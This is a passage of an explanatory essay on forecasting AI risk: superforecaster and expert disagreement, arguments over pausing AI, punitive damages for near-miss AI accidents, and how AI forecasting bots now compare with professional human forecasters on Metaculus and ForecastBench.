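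One commenter on the institute's account thought the concerned group had little choice but to argue this way, because sceptics can point to history, whereas anyone who expects a break with history has to give a long explanation of why. Another agreed that this was probably the reason, but said that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. The second commenter thought that if an argument can't move smart people with good forecasting records even to 1% or 2%, that is strong evidence against it.

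That's a good answer as far as it goes, but the sceptics' summary left out an important point. If survival requires five separate things to go right, and each has a 90% chance, all five go right only 59% of the time. So the concerned group can say that the sceptics rely on a long chain of conditions too. Multiplying probabilities doesn't show which outcome to treat as the default, and that choice greatly affects the answer.

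The commenter who distrusted long arguments also suspected that AI safety researchers want to believe in the risk because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. But believing in a high p(doom) is unpleasant. Glouberman and Gretta Duleba planned a session at Manifest 2024 called "X-risk and your feelings", where small groups would discuss whether people who think the risk is high can still have goals, children or fun. People have reasons to want the belief to be false as well as true, so looking for motives doesn't help either side's case much.

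### Who was right about AI progress?

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

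Across all 38 questions, though, the groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change.

The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so the short-run results give little reason to think the experts are right about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median extinction risk of 1% by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, up from 0.225% without that assumption, while the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. These figures suggest that even if rapid progress convinced the superforecasters that AGI was certain by 2070, they would still put the risk at a sixth of the experts'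 estimate under the same assumption. The rest of the disagreement is about what goals the systems will have, how hard people would be to kill, and how well society would respond.

The misses on AI should still move the sceptics somewhat, because their case relied partly on the world changing slowly. Another test comes in 2030, the deadline for a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. The original forecasts ended on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so they can't show how people reacted to what followed. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has since begun surveying a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy roughly every month, which should make it easier to see who changes their mind and when.

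### Debating what to do

Unlike the institute's participants, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the streamer Destiny may not have held opposing views in their 2023 debate, which Alexander thought was awful. Destiny told Liron Shapira, in *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End* (2026), that he hadn't read deeply into the arguments on either side. He agreed that AI could far surpass human minds and could probably kill everyone. Yet he put the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years at under 1%, saying he hadn't seen anything that looked like a threat to humanity.

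That is close to the position of the sceptics in the 2023 project, who gave little weight to theory without a demonstration. Shapira's best reply was that things may keep improving until they suddenly go very wrong, in which case waiting for a demonstration is a mistake. Destiny raised his estimate by the end, as the episode's title suggests.

Holly Elmore of Pause AI and Brian Chau of Alliance for the Future were a better match. The 2024 schedule listed a debate between them on whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Elmore had organised protests against Meta's open release of its language models and before the UK's AI summit, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. The schedule describes the debate's format but not either speaker's arguments.

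The best general case for a pause is that safety research is progressing more slowly than AI, and people may get only a few attempts at controlling a system more capable than they are. The case against is that delay would harm sick people if AI would cure their diseases, that AI may itself help with safety research, and that a pause may let less careful developers take the lead.

Whether a pause in AI development seems worthwhile depends heavily on a person's p(doom). Eliminating a 0.12% risk of extinction would save about 10 million of the 8 billion people now alive, on average, while cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would save 160 million. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if a pause delayed treatments that would have saved a fifth of them by one year, 12 million more people would die. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% could reasonably reject such a pause while still wanting far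 more spent on safety.

People with a high p(doom) also disagree with each other about what to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* covers a separate 2023 debate in which everyone thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible, and whether it would help.

Daniel Filan's favourite policy requires less agreement in advance. At Manifest in 2024 he planned to build on proposals by Robin Hanson and Gabriel Weil and propose punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the harm done, for AI accidents that were near misses for doom. Ordinary lawsuits can't deter a company from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue it, but a court could make the company pay for the risk each time a lesser accident reveals it. If an accident had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of harm, the company would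 owe $100 billion on top of the damages for the accident itself.

If the sceptics are right, near misses will be rare and companies will seldom pay, but if the concerned group is right, the threat of payment gives companies a reason to be careful before a catastrophe. The policy can't help if the first serious accident kills everyone, and few companies could pay $100 billion without insurance. A court would also have to choose the one-in-a-thousand figure, and expert witnesses would probably disagree about it as much as the tournament's participants did.

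## Can AI systems now forecast as well as the best people?

In June 2024, the best AI forecasters were still less accurate than a good crowd of people. Danny Halawi, a researcher at UC Berkeley, was scheduled to give a Saturday talk at Manifest called "Are Language Models on the Verge of Superhuman Forecasting?" In the description, he answered "not yet" and said he would explore what would close the gap. As of late 2026, teams of AI systems are about as accurate as teams of professional forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. No live test has yet shown the AI teams to be clearly more accurate, and there is much less evidence about longer-term or more unusual questions, which include most questions about AI risk.

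### Halawi's system

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three stages. First, a language model writes search queries about the question and the smaller questions it depends on. For an election, these might cover campaign finance and the economy as well as polls. A model then rates the news articles for relevance and summarises the most relevant ones.

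In the second stage, GPT-4 reads the summaries, restates the question, writes arguments for each answer, weighs them, and checks its first estimate against base rates. The system then averages six forecasts in a way that limits the effect of extreme ones. Three come from ordinary GPT-4 and three from a version the researchers trained further on examples of reasoning that led to better forecasts than the human crowd's.

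They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 40% to one that doesn't. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.4² = 0.16, and her score is their average, 0.10. Someone who says 50% both times scores 0.25.

On 914 test questions, the system scored .179 and the human crowd .149 (lower is better). Most of the system's advantage over a plain model came from reading the news. Its score worsened only to .186 without the extra training, but to .206 with neither the training nor the news.

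The system trailed the crowd most on questions where the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave very low probabilities. If the crowd gives 2% to something that doesn't happen and the system gives 15%, they score 0.0004 and 0.0225, and lower is better. The system beat the crowd, 0.240 to 0.247, when it forecast only early in the period a question was open, had at least five relevant articles, and the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%. The win was modest, since answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250.

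All these questions had already resolved, so the researchers had to restrict the system to older news. This kind of test can easily go wrong, because an article or the model's training data may give away the answer. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews several later claims that AI had matched the best people on past questions, and distrusts them for this reason. In one case, Halawi himself found that another team's result didn't hold up on different questions.

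At Manifest on the morning of Halawi's talk, Metaculus had announced a better test, a contest with $120,000 in prizes for bots that forecast events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. It also ran a workshop where attendees could start building a bot. The contest now runs three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes each season.

### Morrison's plan for cheap forecasts

On Sunday, Josh Morrison used Halawi's result in his slides as one of four signs that good forecasts would soon be "too cheap to meter". Morrison (2024) argues in *A Predictive Revolution?* that governments mostly lack a system for turning what they observe into action, with the Federal Reserve's control of interest rates as an exception. He wanted a government to choose a goal that would save it money, such as more kidney transplants, and use a fund to pay for programmes that an AI predicts will help. The government would then check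 the results, correct the predictions and return the savings to the fund.

He also proposed training a model on the Food and Drug Administration's internal records. The agency would approve a drug when its predicted safety and effectiveness passed a threshold, and collect evidence from patients afterwards.

The first idea is much safer than the second. A failed transplant programme wastes some money, and the failure is fairly easy to see. Under the second, drug companies would learn to write applications that the model scores highly, and its mistakes would harm patients. Morrison did see dangers in accurate prediction. He ended by warning that if governments could reliably predict what makes people behave in a certain way, they could use this to coerce them.

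### How an AI forecaster is built

In his Astral Codex Ten report on Manifest 2026, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. An AI from Preseen, another start-up, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording. The agreement is encouraging, though all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know until 2040.

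These products usually consist of a commercial model such as Claude or ChatGPT and a scaffold, which is a program that takes the model through a long research process. The scaffold may split the work among several copies of the model, give them search tools and combine their answers.

A forecasting bot can be simple. Metaculus prompts its own bots with a news summary and asks them how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about. It also tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

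In autumn 2025, prize-winning bots made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others, and most averaged several forecasts. Some also kept their forecasts within set limits, since a single 99.9% forecast based on a misread article can erase a season's gains. Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Amateurs can build one too, and hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

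### Trading profits

The founders Alexander met at the festival had evidence from trading instead. Preseen's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and FutureSearch was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose.

Luck is a poor explanation for the Kalshi profit. Someone who makes only fair bets and never adds money has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, no matter how they size the bets. Founders who lost money are less likely to talk about it, but luck would be plausible only if there were a great many of them. A 25% lead over the stock market is much easier to get by chance.

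But an AI can beat the other traders on Kalshi without matching the best forecasters. Many of the traders are sports fans, and an AI can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need several hours to find one mistake. Preseen's founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were competing for what was left.

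### Bots against professionals

Metaculus tests accuracy more directly. A team of ten of its professional forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The bot team's score on such a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the bots' probability for what happened divided by the Pros' probability for it. If the bots gave an event 60%, the Pros gave it 70%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.70), or about −15. The last column below converts each season's average score into the probability the bots would have given the right answer on a question where the Pros gave it 70%.

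| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the Pros? | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 70% |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for a year, and then nearly caught up. In the latest results, published on 1 December (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), the Pros' lead was tiny compared with how much the scores varied from question to question. That doesn't prove the teams are equally good. In spring, when both teams answered the same 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their scores ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been somewhat better.

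Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Bots probably gain a lot from teaming up because some of their mistakes cancel out. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team in spring. Adding weak bots lowers a team's score, though, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

The main limitation is the kind of question used. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Good results on such questions are only weak evidence that AI systems can forecast events in 2040.

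### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open seasonal competition with about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. By early July, Preseen's bot was 40th in the summer Cup, which suggests that luck plays a large part. Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning that season at 15%.

On 20 August, a bot called laertes led the Cup with 661 points. Ben Shindel, the highest-ranked person, had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026) reports these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* but says the Cup is more like an exhibition than a strict test. He works with Preseen, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

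Entrants can skip questions, so a high rank may partly reflect how many they answered. In spring, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 people, but it also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the median. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it doesn't have a winner yet.

### Has parity arrived?

In July 2026, Alexander expected AI to match the top professionals in about six months. He extended the trend on a Metaculus graph and added nine months of progress for scaffolding, which put the best AIs at about 31 points and the Pros at 36. At 0.9 points a month, the AIs would close the five-point gap in five and a half months.

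On another benchmark, ForecastBench, AI systems already appeared to match the superforecasters. ForecastBench takes some questions from data series, such as economic statistics, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of .101 for the best model and .081 for the superforecasters, and projected parity for late 2026. The following July, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

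Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute is comparing new AIs with an old human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute adjusts for the difference in questions, concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

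According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a more serious problem is that a program could look about as good as the superforecasters on the market questions by copying the market price. Forecasters are given the current price on these questions, and by 11 August none of the 527 tested, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten it.

The Metaculus results are better evidence because people and bots forecast at the same time. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on ordinary questions. "Equal" was fair for teams, but "beat" is too strong for Metaculus's comparison, where the Pros were still slightly ahead.

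### Is there a ceiling near the human level?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about superintelligent AI in the near term, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think the best people are already close to the limit set by chance, which they call "irreducible error".

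Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could find out. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. Someone who says 80% scores 0.22 on average. An error of ten percentage points worsens the average score by only 0.01, so forecasting better improves it very little.

The weak point is the phrase "everything anyone could find out". De Neufville says human forecasters often rely on judgement because full research would take too long. For one Cup question, Preseen's AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If extra reading shows that an apparent 70% chance is really 90%, the best possible average score falls from 0.21 to 0.09. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much useful public information about world politics goes unread, which nobody has measured.

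Alexander generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, but he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. In his Astral Codex Ten report, he treats it as a test of how far other AI skills will advance. If forecasting ability levels off at the top human level, AI persuasion and research might do the same, at least for a while. If it keeps rising, he thinks people should expect other skills to far exceed the human maximum too. He expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

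This is a fair test of the prediction, but a less useful one for AI in general. If the bots stop improving, it might be because elections are unpredictable, and mathematics and engineering have no comparable limit. AI is already solving important open problems in mathematics. A large AI lead in forecasting would be more informative, because it would show that it is possible to do much better than the best people even at a messy skill that draws on general knowledge.

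The prediction has held so far, but a tie in 2026 doesn't favour either side, because anyone who expects AI to overtake people also expects it to match them first. The change in the bots' score from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to show whether they are still gaining. A lead of five points or more would probably be clear within one season.

Even then, people might disagree about what "meaningfully" means. The Pros can also use AI. In an experiment with 991 participants that Metaculus cites, a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made people 24–28% more accurate. If the Pros rely on the same models as the bots, the two teams could stay close for a long time without having reached a natural limit.

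Metaculus's questions also cover much more than geopolitics. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) makes a narrower comparison of forecasts by experts and the Metaculus community with those of the companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic. But it has expert forecasts for only six main events, which is far too few to separate skill from luck.

### The treaty forecasts

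Alexander also asked the AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. People in the AI safety movement, including Alexander, had recently put a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty. He admits to an "uh oh" moment, but decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at. He acknowledges that this looks bad, because in the same essay he worries that other people will refuse to trust AI forecasters.

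His reply has some support. Both superforecasters and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Alexander's example is that in summer 2026 each group gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year.

However, it isn't clear which way this error affects the treaty question. Faster progress might frighten both governments into an agreement, but it might also leave them too little time to negotiate one and make winning the race look more valuable. Knowing more about AI also doesn't make someone a better judge of Chinese and American diplomacy. Much of the question is whether rival powers will accept intrusive inspections, which is closer to ordinary geopolitics than to mathematics.

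Alexander also applied his rule unevenly. The question about colds had a fourteen-year horizon and depended on technology that doesn't exist yet, but he was pleased when the AIs agreed with a superforecaster on it. He should have decided which questions were out of range before he saw the answers.

Forecasting tests reveal little about accuracy on very small probabilities, which is a better reason for doubt. If the treaty's true chance were 5%, the expected Brier score of a forecaster who said 1% would be only 0.04² = 0.0016 worse than that of one who said 5%. A benchmark could easily miss that error, even though it makes the treaty look five times less likely than it is. The agreement between FutureSearch and Preseen is also weaker evidence than it seems, since their systems may share the same underlying models and sources.

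The question was also narrow, since a treaty that relied on human inspectors instead of cryptography wouldn't count. Alexander gives no deadline, and the chance by 2028 could be very different from the chance by 2050.

He could accept both figures and still support the campaign. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. Raising the chance of a treaty by one percentage point would then reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 8 million lives on average in a world of 8 billion. But if the chance starts at 1%, the campaign would have to double it to achieve that, which is a good reason not to spend everything on one kind of treaty.

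The campaign needs to know how much its work would change the odds, and AI forecasters are weaker at predicting this. The Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's November essay and found that they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Experts told Alexander that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Morrison's plan has the same difficulty, because a government choosing between transplant programmes has to predict what each would achieve if funded.

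Questions about cause and effect are even harder to score, because history happens only once. The institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, replay from that point many times, and compare the results with the AI's predictions.
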